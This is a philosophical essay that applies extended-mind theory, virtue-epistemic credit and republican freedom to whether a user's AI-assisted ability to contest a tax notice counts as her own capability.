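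The measure assumes that literate people help the others in their household, but they might not. Basu, Narayan and Ravallion, in *Is knowledge shared within households?*, note that sharing knowledge can raise a family's income but also shift the balance of power within it, so a member who has knowledge may prefer not to share it. In household survey data from Bangladesh, they found that illiterate adults who lived with a literate person earned more in work off the farm than similar adults who did not. That suggests some sharing, though people who live with a literate person may differ from others in ways a survey does not record. Help also extends beyond the household. Chakravarty and Majumder point out that in rural India people from illiterate families often ask a literate neighbour to fill in a bank form or write a letter.

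Marta can read a little, but for official letters she is much like an isolated illiterate who now has someone to read for her. Basu and Foster's idea fits her because it gives partial credit for access to a skill without counting her as having the skill, and one could try to count an assistant's help in the same way. But using the same partial credit, α, for everyone hides how much depends on the task and the helper. A neighbour who can fill in a bank form may be unable to help with a tax assessment.

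### How an assistant differs from a human helper

A friend's help is part of a relationship that can be valuable in itself. Foster and Handy add that people are free to choose their relationships, and that different sets of relationships may provide different external capabilities. A friend who knows that Marta hates quarrelling with officials might suggest the weak appeal before she thinks of it, while an assistant has only what she has told it and any records it keeps. But relationships also have drawbacks. A cousin who reads her tax letters learns what she earns and may expect something in return. With the assistant, she does not have to rely on anyone's goodwill at home or wait until someone has a free evening.

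Marta pays for the assistant, so she may have a contract and some legal rights, whereas the second farmer can hardly complain to a consumer court when his friend stops passing on prices. But the friend can fit his help to one neighbour, while a company designs its product for customers in general. Payment also gives Marta less influence than it would over a human helper. One of Pettit's helpers does as the person wishes because she could dismiss him. A lawyer with forty clients would notice if Marta left, but a company with millions of subscribers would not. She could switch to another assistant if a suitable one exists, but threatening to leave would do little to change the one she has.

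Basu and Foster's measure assumes that one person can use a reader's help without leaving less for another. This is doubtful when three relatives bring letters to a human reader on the same evening, and *Generalized measures of literacy* (2004) relaxes the assumption by letting the benefit depend on how many literate people a household has, or how many for each illiterate person. The assumption fits an AI assistant better, because it can serve a whole town at once. On the other hand, human helpers' mistakes are mostly separate, even though the helpers vary in quality, as Foster and Handy note. When a cousin misunderstands a tax term, one shop sends a bad letter, whereas the same error in a widely used assistant could appear in thousands of letters in a week.

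Customers might still control the company together. Pettit describes how citizens can influence a government without doing much themselves, because officials fear their reaction, activists who represent them apply pressure, and some rules make those in power suffer when the public does. He calls the resulting freedom modest and collective. A company that sells assistants could face similar pressure from lost sales, consumer groups and regulators. This might work well for preferences that most customers share, such as wanting accurate translations. It would work badly for Marta's preference for two polite lines, because if an update made the assistant strengthen every appeal, most customers would probably be pleased and the company would have little reason to change it back.

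## When a tool counts as part of a person's mind

When we compare Marta's assistant with a cousin or a lawyer, we assume that the assistant is separate from Marta. The extended mind thesis challenges this assumption. If the assistant is part of Marta's mind, its command of the official language might belong to her much as Vasanti's sewing skill belongs to Vasanti, and so might be an internal capability.

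### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape mentally or press a button to rotate it on the screen. The paper cites Kirsh and Maglio, who calculated that a quarter turn takes about a second mentally but only about 0.3 seconds with the button, and who found that players often use the button to see whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the button does. They consider the implant's work part of the player's thinking. The button does the same computation and differs only in being outside the skull, so the dispute is about whether that location matters.

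Andy Clark and David Chalmers call their general rule the *parity principle*. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of a cognitive process if it does something that we would readily call part of such a process had it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example extends the idea from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, available to use. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him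 what memory does for her. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and on their view he has a different belief from Otto although nothing in his head is different.

A common reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about where the museum is when he reads it. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, answers that we don't describe Inga as believing that her memory contains the address and then consulting her memory. Otto uses his notebook just as automatically, so the extra step would be equally artificial in his case.

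Without some restriction, a person's mind would include every library she visited. Clark therefore gives three rough conditions for a resource outside the body:

1. It is reliably available and the person typically uses it. Otto won't say that he doesn't know something until he has looked it up.
2. The person more or less automatically endorses what it supplies, and trusts it about as much as a clear memory.
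3. She can easily get the information when she needs it.

In their 1998 paper, Clark and Chalmers also noted that every entry is in the notebook because Otto consciously accepted it at some point, but they doubted that belief requires this. Using the three conditions, Clark accepts the notebook and the implant but excludes a book on a shelf at home. Other people usually fail to meet the conditions too, though an unusually close couple might meet them, and Clark and Chalmers thought a person's accountant might hold some of her beliefs.

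### An AI assistant under Clark's conditions

Marta's assistant does reasonably well on availability, since it is on her phone and she uses it for every official letter. It sometimes goes offline, but Clark and Chalmers do not think that an occasional disconnection matters. Otto still has his beliefs when he showers without his notebook, just as Inga still has hers when she is asleep. It would matter if the assistant were often missing when Marta needed it, so a ban on phones at the tax office counter would weaken her case more than a weekend without a signal.

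Ease of access depends on the question. Marta can get the meaning of a word in a few seconds, but to find out whether a supplier's refund belongs in this year's accounts, she may have to rephrase the question several times and compare answers that do not quite agree. Clark and Chalmers discuss a woman, Lucy, who can retrieve what she needs from her own memory, but slowly. They would be more reluctant to say that she believed something if she had to struggle to retrieve it and got mixed results.

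Automatic endorsement is the condition that is difficult to meet. Clark excluded mobile access to Google because it failed this condition, and he and Chalmers had expected the Internet to fail it too unless the user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". Many people now fit that description. The condition depends on whether a person accepts the tool's answers automatically, not on whether she is wise to do so. A trader who believes whatever her assistant tells her would therefore meet it. Marta would not, because she asks about each paragraph and compares the answers with her books.

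*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) draws the same conclusion about language models in general. It argues that people should not automatically endorse what these models produce, based on results on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It also finds that automatic endorsement is the main way teams of humans and AI systems fail. A language model used well is therefore "consulted, not extended".

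Clark is more hopeful about AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued in a 2025 paper that generative AI can in principle be part of an extended mind, and that people who use it this way need *extended cognitive hygiene*. These are critical habits that ensure the thinking they hand over adds to their own abilities and does not degrade them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, saw a structural similarity between the extended mind thesis and the way people build and use language models that retrieve documents to help them answer.

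Hygiene seems to conflict with the second condition. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark says that if Otto noticed someone tampering with his notebook and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. One way to reconcile the two is to check the tool instead of every answer. Marta could spend a month comparing the assistant's translations with her cousin's, find that it is dependable on vocabulary and poor on deadlines, and then trust it about vocabulary only. This could still meet the condition, because Clark asks only for "more-or-less" automatic endorsement, and people also learn to distrust their own memories on some subjects, such as names. But this works only if the assistant's mistakes follow a pattern she can learn. If it misreads one ordinary word in two hundred for no apparent reason, she has to keep checking or accept some errors.

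The other option is to give trust less weight. Heersmink, in *Mind and Artifact*, treats it as one of several dimensions of how closely a person and a tool are coupled, along with reliability, durability, the speed of information flow and how far the tool is tailored to one user. He also distinguishes the directions in which information flows. A road sign only gives information. Otto puts information into his notebook and later takes it out. Someone writing an essay puts down a rough outline, thinks of details as she looks at it, and changes the outline in response, so that each step depends on the last. Heersmink thinks the person and the tool are then so closely connected that it is better to regard them as one system. Marta's work on her objection is more like the essay than like Otto's notebook, because the assistant revises the draft in response to her questions, and the new draft prompts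 more questions. In this respect she is more closely coupled to her assistant than Otto is to his notebook, though she is less closely coupled in another.

Unlike Otto's notebook, which returns only what he put in it, an assistant also writes sentences nobody has written before. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes the word *midtended* for this kind of process, which it places between creation that a person steers from within and processes that extend into outside material. The term suits the drafted objection because Marta intended to make the point about the refund but did not intend any particular sentence in a language she reads poorly.

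### AI extenders

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) develops a version of the extended mind thesis for AI. It defines a *cognitive extender* as something outside the body that is coupled to a person in a way that enables or improves her cognition, and whose whole benefit disappears when it is removed. If her own ability has declined while she used the extender, removing it may leave her worse off than before she had it. An *AI extender* is a cognitive extender in which AI is directly responsible for what the person and the tool can do together.

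Extenders are AI systems that work as part of a person's thinking, unlike autonomous systems, which perform a task in place of the person.

| Notation | Arrangement | Example with tax letters |
|---|---|---|
| A ← E | The system replaces the person | Pavel's assistant answers his letters on a standing instruction |
| A + E | Person and system contribute separately | A trader supplies bank records and receives a finished objection |
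| A[E] | The system extends the person | Marta questions and corrects the draft as it develops |
| A with E internalised | The person has learned what the system does and no longer needs it | Marta writes the next objection herself |
| A[∅] | The extender has gone | Marta stands at the counter without her phone |

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation as an example. Someone who submits a whole text and collects the result has externalised the task. If she studies the result and learns better ways of translating, she has internalised something. The machine extends her mind when she uses it regularly and interactively, learning which passages she can leave to it and which of its sentences make no sense. They expect a person who knows a little of both languages to translate much better this way than either she or the machine could alone.

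On this account, correcting the machine is part of being extended by it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers this account because it does not require the person to endorse the tool's output automatically. In a later chapter, *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, Vold and Hernández-Orallo still ask whether the person rarely questions the tool's output, but they follow Heersmink in treating such trust as a matter of degree.

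The same account explains why Pavel is not a counterexample to the thesis, even though he accepts everything his assistant does. Otto reads the address and then acts on it, but Pavel doesn't use anything his assistant finds out in his own reasoning, so he and the assistant don't form a coupled process. Hernández-Orallo and Vold regard the tool's lack of autonomy as crucial. The same product can be an extender for one customer and a replacement for another, or both for the same customer on different days.

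Vold and Hernández-Orallo also give up strict parity. The parity principle compares a tool with something a brain could do, so it is hard to apply to tools that do what no brain can. They rely instead on *complementarity*, the idea that inner and outer resources can do different jobs within one process if they work together closely enough. They point out that AI extenders resemble other people more than notebooks, because these tools recognise speech and faces and produce language. The relevant precedent is therefore the case of the accountant, which Clark and Chalmers accepted only when trust and reliance are high.

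### Adams and Aizawa on coupling

Clark and Chalmers observe that removing the external component of a coupled system lowers the person's competence, just as losing part of her brain would. The philosophers Adams and Aizawa object that being coupled to a mind is not the same as being part of it. A power cut would also lower the competence of someone who relies on an AI tool, but the power station is not part of her mind. Two-way influence between a person and a thing doesn't make the thing part of her mind either, since a gardener and a hedge also influence each other.

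Defenders of the thesis can reply that they never claimed influence alone makes something part of a mind. The address in Otto's notebook explains why he turns into 53rd Street, whereas the power station gives Marta no information to reason with. Clark adds that a notebook cannot think by itself, but neither can a single neuron, so what matters is the job each does in the larger system.

Adams and Aizawa need an account of what makes a process cognitive, and in a 2001 paper they offered two suggestions. The first was that cognition requires content that does not depend on convention. Ink marks have meaning only because people agree on one, while thoughts have meaning without any agreement. Clark replies that a person can solve a problem by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets, which is certainly thinking even though the meaning of the circles is conventional. Adams and Aizawa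 admitted that it was unclear how far every cognitive state must have content that is independent of convention.

They also suggested that science groups things by underlying causes. Human memory shows regular effects, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list, and they doubted that any interesting laws cover people using notebooks, photo albums and tattoos. Clark answers that nobody can settle this by reflection alone, and that the brain's own mechanisms may be just as mixed.

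These replies show that the thesis is coherent, but they give a doubter little reason to accept it. Clark concedes that information in public space probably never works in quite the same way as information in the brain. He thinks a rough similarity is enough, and he sees no way to argue further with people whose intuitions differ.

### Rupert's embedded mind

The philosopher Robert Rupert offers an alternative that accepts nearly all the same facts. *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative* (Cassinadri and Fasoli, 2023) describes his *embedded* view, on which outside objects can deeply affect thinking through intense feedback without becoming part of it. Hybrid processes can combine a thinking brain with a resource that does not think. On this view, Marta's mind stays in her head, and the assistant is a very important part of her surroundings.

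Clark and Chalmers's best reply is that the extended view gives simpler explanations. Otto went to 53rd Street because he believed the museum was there, and mentioning the notebook in every explanation of what he does would be pointless. But Cassinadri and Fasoli cite Sprevak's assessment that each view is simpler in one respect and more complicated in another. The extended view explains behaviour more simply but requires accepting stranger minds. Sprevak and Barker have argued that no experiment can currently distinguish the two views, and Cassinadri and Fasoli call the result a stalemate.

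Some philosophers argue on moral grounds for the extended view, on which a tool can be part of a person's mind, over the embedded view, on which it only supports the mind. Caroline King considers Dana, a student who can plan her work only with a graphic organiser, a tool for setting out ideas visually. King argues that if the organiser can be part of Dana's mind, it has given her "improved cognitive capabilities" rather than just helping her get round an impairment. She thinks the embedded view makes students like Dana look less capable than they are, which is a serious reason to prefer the extended view. Vold makes a similar argument. Cassinadri and Fasoli object to the assumption that the morally preferable view is also the correct description, and complain that these philosophers never say how closely a person and a tool must be coupled.

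Nussbaum's theory gives another reason to resist King's argument. Combined capabilities already include outside conditions, so Dana can have a claim to her organiser whether or not it is part of her mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies that restrict their AI systems. It holds that disrupting the surroundings in which someone is actively reasoning requires justification, even if the system only supports her thinking.

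### From extended mind to internal capability

King comes close to the step that would make the assistant's abilities Marta's own. Set out in Nussbaum's terms, the argument is:

1. The assistant is part of Marta's mind.
2. The states of any part of a person's mind are states of that person.
3. A trained or developed state of a person that enables her to choose a functioning, given the right circumstances, is an internal capability.
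4. The assistant's command of the official language is such a state.
5. So Marta's assisted ability to deal with official letters is an internal capability.

The moral argument for extension cannot support the first premise here because the reasoning would be circular. The tool would count as part of Marta's mind because we ought to regard her as more capable, and she would count as more capable because the tool is part of her mind.

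Clark and Chalmers accept something like the second premise, since they conclude that Otto himself is best seen as a system combining an organism and outside resources. Others can take tools just as seriously without accepting that premise. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts the extended mind with *distributed cognition*, an approach to studying how people and tools share cognitive work without assuming that the work takes place in one individual's mind. On that approach, the ability to contest the notice could belong to Marta and the assistant together, and it would not follow that the ability was a state of Marta.

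The fourth premise moves from information to skill. Otto's notebook stores facts, and the philosopher Terry Dartnall objected that stored text is not enough for knowledge. He would not know nuclear physics just because a chip in his head gave him access to a treatise on it, which might even be in a language he could not read. Clark replied that people can memorize a Latin text without understanding it, and that this still counts as some kind of knowledge. It may, but it isn't knowledge of Latin. The sentence that Marta's cousin taught her was in her memory but did not enable her to contest anything. Similarly, Twin Otto's notebook is part of his mind, but he cannot find the museum. Something can therefore be part of a person's mind without giving them the capability that matters.

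The Tetris case is a better model for the assistant because the outside part carries out a process. Suppose an implant translated every official sentence Marta saw into her first language. Many of us would say that she could now read official letters, in a roundabout way. By the parity principle, the assistant's translating would then also be part of her reading while it happens. This is the strongest form of the argument, but three facts about the assistant count against it.

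#### The assistant's skill was not trained in her

One objection is that Nussbaum's internal capabilities are trained or developed, and Marta did not train the assistant's grasp of the language. Clark answered a similar objection from Ron Chrisley, who suggested that a person's memory differs from a notebook because she grew up with it. Clark replied that only a resource's present role counts. Nussbaum's paper on Aristotle partly supports him, since it defines internal capability by what a person could choose at a given time, without reference to how she came to be that way. If a pill made Marta fluent in the official language, we would hardly deny her the capability just because she had taken no lessons.

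So a lack of training does not defeat the argument by itself. But if an untrained skill counts as internal, a government could hand out phones in place of schooling, which is the same problem that arises from treating the assistant as a surrogate.

#### The same system serves other people

Clark also denies that a mental resource must be private. If scientists found a way for someone else to tap into his memories, he says, the memories would still be his. Two people, or in principle a million, could therefore share part of their minds.

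But the shared memories in his example began as a particular person's memories. Most of what the assistant can do has no such connection to Marta, since it would translate the notice equally well for the shopkeeper next door. The record of their conversations does belong to her in particular, including what she has told it about her suppliers and the corrections she has made. On Heersmink's dimension of tailoring to the user, that record scores much higher than the language model behind the assistant.

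#### The company may change it overnight

If Twin Otto's belief differs from Otto's because his notebook has a different entry, then Marta's abilities change when the company installs a different model behind her assistant, even if she is asleep at the time. Her internal capability to deal with official letters could shrink overnight although her brain, health and schooling stayed the same.

Clark would point out that brains are vulnerable too. The possibility that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's memory does not deprive her of her beliefs now. He thinks the relevant question is whether the risk is normal for the kind of creature she is, and he takes the precautions people actually use as a good guide. But surgeons do not routinely alter people's memories, while a company may update its product every few weeks. A cautious user would check the assistant again after each update, and by Clark's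 own account it would then stop being part of the user's mind. If Marta never heard about an update and kept trusting the assistant, it would remain part of her mind, so whether she had the internal capability would depend partly on whether she knew about the update.

This is a strange result for a theory that is supposed to guide governments. It also makes Nussbaum's distinction between internal and combined capabilities much less useful, since a new version of a product is a clear example of changed circumstances. A defender of the argument could reply that minds are less stable than we thought, but Nussbaum would then need a new term for the abilities Marta keeps when the product changes, which are the ones "internal" was meant to describe. The definition of an extender also counts against the argument, because the whole benefit of an extender disappears with the tool.

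Some of what is on Marta's phone might still count as part of her mind. Suppose she keeps a list of forty official terms with explanations in her first language. She checked each one with her cousin before adding it, and now uses the list without rechecking it. Updates to the assistant don't change the list. It meets Clark's three conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does, and she also consciously accepted every entry at one time. If any outside object can hold a person's beliefs, this list holds Marta's beliefs about what the forty terms mean, though she still could not read the rest of the letter.

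## When success with a tool is credited to its user

Marta might deserve credit for winning her objection even if no part of the assistant belongs to her mind. This kind of credit is central to *virtue epistemology*, the theory that knowledge is success due to a person's own intellectual abilities. Someone who correctly guesses that a train leaves at nine doesn't know it, because luck explains her success better than ability does.

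### The credit test

Pritchard, English and Ravenscroft (2021), in *Extended cognition, assistive technology and education*, apply this theory to devices for disabled pupils. On their account, a person's success with a tool is credited to her if it is significantly, though not necessarily primarily, due to her *cognitive agency*, the use of her own intellectual abilities. But they define "significantly" as more due to her agency than to other factors, which blurs the difference between the two words. A looser reading would require only that her abilities make a real contribution to the success. Marta meets this looser requirement more easily, since the assistant wrote every official sentence in her letter.

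The standard for giving credit may also change. According to *Socializing virtue epistemology* (2025), some philosophers are redefining credit and agency to fit the ways people gain knowledge from one another.

A reliable source of answers is not enough for credit. We credit a person's abilities when she sees something, but not when she has a correct hunch, even if her hunches happen to be reliable. Pritchard and colleagues explain the difference by *cognitive integration*, the degree to which a process works together with, and is checked by, a person's other mental abilities. Suppose a woman remembers leaving her car in the garage but seems to see it in the street. The conflict makes her ask whether to trust her memory or her eyes. When the two agree, each guides the other without her having to reflect. A tool is integrated if it works with her other abilities in the same way. For example,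 if she had a note that the car was in the garage but saw it in the street, she would ask whether to trust the note or her eyes.

This kind of credit is different from praise. A man who sees a bus coming succeeds because of his eyesight, but nobody would praise him for it.

### Using a tool and integrating it

A pupil who merely uses an assistive device treats it as an instrument. Once she has integrated it, she uses it as fluently as her own memory or perception, and what she achieves with it is credited to her. Pritchard and colleagues call this *extended cognitive integration*.

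They think Otto probably fails this test, even if his notebook meets Clark's conditions. Looking something up in a notebook is unlike remembering it, and they are inclined to credit the notebook, rather than his cognitive agency, with his finding the museum. This is mainly an intuition. One could reply that Otto chose what to write down and keeps the notebook because he knows he will forget, so his abilities explain a good deal about how the address came to be in the notebook, though little about his reading it there.

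Pupils must move from using a device to integrating it, and Pritchard and colleagues suggest that they do so through *productive struggle*, difficulty that makes a learner examine the limits of what she knows and can do, and so extend them. They contrast it with *unproductive struggle*, where the task is too easy for her, and *destructive struggle*, which discourages her so much that she stops learning. Much of the research behind the idea concerns mathematics teaching.

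### Max's braille devices

To explore this suggestion, the three researchers held a group interview in May 2018 with five teachers at a British school for children with vision impairments. They included a deputy head, an assistive technology specialist and a mobility specialist, and one of the five was visually impaired himself. The published account focuses on a boy the researchers call Max, who was blind and had some hearing loss. He had used a single braille device for email, Facebook, stories and schoolwork, but its maker was ending support for it.

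Max's first replacement device was a BrailleNote Touch. He lost work on it, ran into repeated faults and stopped trusting it, and his teachers had not yet been fully trained to use it. The school brought in a trainer, who dealt with nearly all the concerns Max had listed, but he still did not take to the device. With his mother's support, he tried another, called a Brailliant. When a teacher typed, the words appeared in braille, which was much faster for Max than trying to hear speech. Many commands resembled those on his old device, and he soon knew features that his teacher did not. The two of them sometimes spent ten minutes teasing each other about chess. The teacher thought Max had become happier and more confident.

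Pritchard and colleagues interpret the first struggle as destructive and the second as productive. In their view, the BrailleNote Touch remained an instrument, while the Brailliant started to become an extension of Max, so we would naturally credit him with what he did with it. They also conclude that integration does not require perfectly smooth use. Max might still get confused, provided the confusion led him to think about the problem and solve it.

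The study is weak evidence for the role of struggle. The researchers interviewed no pupils, and they chose Max's case because it illustrated the kinds of struggle that interested them. The devices also differed in other ways. The Brailliant suited his hearing loss, worked much like the device he already knew and was his own choice, so he might have integrated it easily however he had learned to use it. His happiness is also weak evidence about credit, since people can be delighted with an instrument. The researchers describe their work as a pilot study and ask for further research.

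### Three ways of working with the assistant

Suppose Marta pastes the notice and her bank records into the assistant and sends the reply unread. The assistant identifies the refund, and the office drops the charge. Marta's abilities explain very little of this success beyond her decision to respond. Even if the assistant were nearly always right, she would not earn credit, just as she would not earn it for reliable hunches. Integration is missing because she never compared anything the assistant wrote with anything she knew.

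Marta could still deserve blame. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that a person earns credit for a good result only through effort, talent or sacrifice, but can deserve blame just for being careless. If the unread letter gave the tax office a false figure, Marta would have to answer for it, though she could claim little credit if it succeeded. The researchers expect this asymmetry to create "achievement gaps" at work, where people use AI to produce good results that nobody can claim as an achievement.

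In the original story, she questions and corrects the draft, and the office drops the charge because she recognised its mistake and found the proof. Her abilities explain this success even on the stricter reading of "significantly", so she deserves credit for showing that the charge was wrong. She deserves hardly any credit for the letter's correct official prose, which her abilities do not explain.

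Marta can earn this credit without integrating the assistant. A doctor who uses a thermometer gets credit for the diagnosis, although few people would call the thermometer part of the doctor's mind. Integration matters for whether Marta also gets credit for the assistant's share of the work, such as understanding the official language.

In the third case, Marta has used the assistant for months and learned that it tends to err on deadlines and refunds, so she reads most of a draft quickly and slows down at dates and refunds. This is the closest of the three cases to integration, because she uses her other knowledge when something looks wrong, as does the woman who sees her car in the street. Marta may now spend less effort on each letter, but her success still depends on an ability she has developed. Her months of finding mistakes are also a plausible example of productive struggle. If the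 assistant had made mistakes at random, she might have given up on it, as Max did with the BrailleNote Touch.

Her selective checking also eases the conflict Smart and Clowes describe between accepting outside information automatically and examining it carefully. Cassinadri (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Technology-Education Tension*, similarly wants students to learn when it is better to hand a task over completely. He recommends exercises in which they compare and correct a chatbot's answers and justify their criteria, because this takes considerable agency even when the chatbot wrote the text.

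Cassinadri also adapts the philosopher Fasoli's classification of tools. A *substitutive* tool does most of a task that the person could do alone. A *complementary* tool does a limited part of such a task. A *constitutive* tool makes a contribution without which the person could not do the task at all. Marta can check the accounts herself, so for that task the assistant is substitutive when she sends its reply unread and complementary when she works through the draft. For understanding the notice, it is constitutive in all three cases. The credit she deserves therefore varies, even though she depends on the assistant for the language equally in each case.

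### Whether AI makes people more intelligent

Nyholm (2023) sets a higher standard in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*. He starts from the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. The program could not move the stones, so a DeepMind employee placed them where it recommended. Nyholm imagines that the employee hardly knows the game and receives the moves through a hidden earpiece. An onlooker would think he played better than the champion.

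Nyholm considers two tests of whether a tool has enhanced its user's intelligence, which he takes to be a set of cognitive capacities that help people understand the world and achieve their goals in line with their values. The first test requires only that the tool enable someone to act in ways that are good or have good effects. A man who follows AlphaGo's instructions in a game of Go passes this test because he wins. The second test, which Nyholm thinks may be better, also requires that the person deserve praise for what he does. The man fails it because following instructions shows no special effort, talent, sacrifice or excellence.

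For the same reason, someone who only writes a prompt earns little credit for the result. Nyholm once asked ChatGPT what Martin Heidegger would think about the ethics of AI, and it immediately produced a short essay he thought was better than anything he could have written on the spot. A student who handed in such an essay as her own would seem to have an impressive ability until her teacher learned where the essay came from.

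Nyholm concludes that AI truly enhances someone's intelligence only if it extends her mind and she can justifiably take credit for what she does with that extended mind. Otherwise, it is only a *quasi-enhancement*, which lets her act as if she were more intelligent. The first condition is harder to meet when systems are more autonomous. He reports that Chalmers suggested in a 2023 talk that ChatGPT might work too independently to extend its user's mind. Marta's unread reply is a clear case of quasi-enhancement by this standard. She has a better claim to credit in the third case, but whether the assistant extends her mind remains disputed.

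The second test is weak because praise is a poor measure of ability. An adult who reads a newspaper deserves no praise for it and shows no excellence that sets her apart, but she can read. People often need less effort to do something as they get better at it. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, raise this problem with an invented athlete, Ilari, who has ADHD and sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. At first he can stay calm only with enormous effort, for which his coach praises him. Then a smartwatch begins to warn him of an attack and remind him how to calm down. Perhaps he now deserves less praise for each success, but he has become better at controlling himself. Virtue epistemologists ask whether his success is due to his own abilities, which avoids treating his earlier difficulty as an advantage.

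### How much credit other people give

People's ordinary judgments fit part of Nyholm's view. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) analysed responses from 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who published a blog post after skimming it. Robin had either written the post without AI, generated it with a standard chatbot, or generated it with a *personalised* chatbot that had been further trained on Robin's earlier writing. When the post did a lot of good, participants rated how much credit Robin deserved on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the differences in average ratings.

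| Country | Unaided writing minus standard chatbot | Personalised minus standard chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 18.5 | 14.3 |
| United States | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| China | 11.8 | 5.1 (not statistically significant) |
| Singapore | No usable comparison | 17.6 |

In the three countries with data on unaided writing, participants gave Robin clearly less credit for writing with the standard chatbot than for writing unaided, but not significantly less for writing with the personalised one. When the post did harm, using a chatbot did not reduce the blame Robin received, and British participants blamed Robin more for using one.

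Robin did no more work on the post when using the personalised chatbot, so participants may have given Robin credit for the earlier writing that went into the chatbot. If so, they might also give Marta more credit when her assistant draws on months of her corrections. But Robin only skimmed the post in every version, so the experiment did not test how much credit people give to someone who questions and corrects a draft. It also measured how much credit people give, which may differ from how much a user deserves.

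### Whether a capability has to be earned

A wheelchair user who can cross town whenever she likes has the capability to get about, and she doesn't need to earn it. Pritchard and colleagues leave wheelchairs out of their test because wheelchairs do not process information. People also don't need to earn the capability to be healthy or to pay the right amount of tax. If every capability required credit, we would return to the "athletic" picture that Cohen attributed to Sen, and people who needed the most help would often have the fewest capabilities.

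Other functionings consist partly in doing something oneself. Nussbaum's list includes practical reason, which involves forming a view of what is good and thinking critically about how to plan one's life. If Marta simply followed an assistant's plan, even an excellent one, she would not be exercising practical reason. Telakivi and colleagues describe an invented user, Reko, whose assistant schedules his tasks and suggests his replies until he no longer feels in charge of his decisions. Another, Sari, buys a device that prompts her to do the right thing. She behaves as well as before but gradually loses her own motivation to do so.

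A capability is an opportunity, so a person can have one without having already succeeded. But for functionings like these, she has the capability only if her success, should she pursue it, would be significantly due to her own agency. Marta meets this condition for contesting the charge, because she would supply the reason and judge the reply. Pavel does not, although he may well have the capability to pay the right amount of tax.

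Education often depends on this condition too. *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding* describes understanding as a widely accepted fundamental aim of education. A student does not understand a topic just because her assistant can explain it. Virtue epistemologists also value traits such as attentiveness and open-mindedness for their own sake, as parts of a good life, so a correct answer cannot replace them.

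Pritchard and colleagues argue that once a pupil has integrated a device, there is little reason to assess her without it. This is convincing when Max sits a history exam, since the school wants to test his understanding of history, not how well he sees. It is less convincing if Marta takes a reading exam in the official language with her assistant switched on, because the assistant would do the reading that the exam tests. Cassinadri allows for both cases. A teacher might ban calculators while children learn arithmetic, and later approve of a physics student using one for a difficult calculation.

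## Who can withdraw the tool

Max learned to use his first braille device well, but he still had to replace it because its maker was ending support. Being skilled with a tool and getting credit for what one does with it don't give a person any say over whether it stays available. The company that runs Marta's assistant could close the service, and a government could order it to. Philosophers disagree about whether an ability that others can take away like this counts as a capability.

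### Pettit on favour

Pettit denies that an option is a capability if the person has it only by someone's favour. He holds that a person is free only if their preference decides what happens, without depending on the goodwill of anyone who can withdraw it whenever they like. An option that fails this condition is *favour-dependent*.

Pettit imagines an oil-rich potentate who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. He pays for food centres, foreign teachers, subsidised helicopters and flights to the best hospitals abroad. Each subject can choose whether to use any of this, and the potentate will probably go on paying. Pettit grants that these people have good prospects of being fed, taught and healthy, but denies that they have the capabilities, because nothing binds the potentate to continue, however likely he is to do so.

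Pettit's argument for the condition resembles his argument that a prisoner does not become free by coming to like prison. Suppose a master constantly interferes with his servant because she annoys him. She learns to flatter him, or to like him, or to hide what she is doing, and he leaves her alone. If she could be free while depending on his favour, she would have made herself free by ingratiation. Pettit thinks this is as hard to accept as the prisoner becoming free by liking prison.

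The parallel is not exact, because the prisoner gains no options by changing his tastes. The servant who flatters her master can now do things she could not do before, much as if she had bought the right to do them, though she gives up some dignity. But she has no protection if the flattery stops working. Pettit's argument is therefore convincing as a proof that her freedom is incomplete, but less so that she has gained no options.

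The condition comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as the absence of *domination*. One person dominates another if she has the power to interfere in the other's choices *arbitrarily*, that is, without having to take account of the interests the other would openly claim. She need not use the power. In *A life of one's own*, De Wispelaere and Casassas (2013) distinguish domination from merely lacking an option, which they call unfortunate but not in itself a wrong. By this standard, Marta is less free if a company could close her account on a whim, even if it never does, but not if a storm cuts her connection for a month.

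### Sen's three cases

Sen replied to Pettit with three versions of one story, which Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, sets out. They concern a disabled woman, A:

1. Nobody helps A, so she cannot leave her house.
2. Volunteers with goodwill always help her, so she can go out whenever she wants.
3. She has well-paid servants who must obey her, so she can go out whenever she wants.

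Sen sets aside whether the servants themselves are free. On the republican view, A is free to go out when she has servants, but not when she has volunteers, because she then depends on their goodwill. The view therefore classes her as unfree whether volunteers help her or nobody does. Sen holds that A can go out with either kind of help. He thinks freedom has several aspects and that republicans attend to only one.

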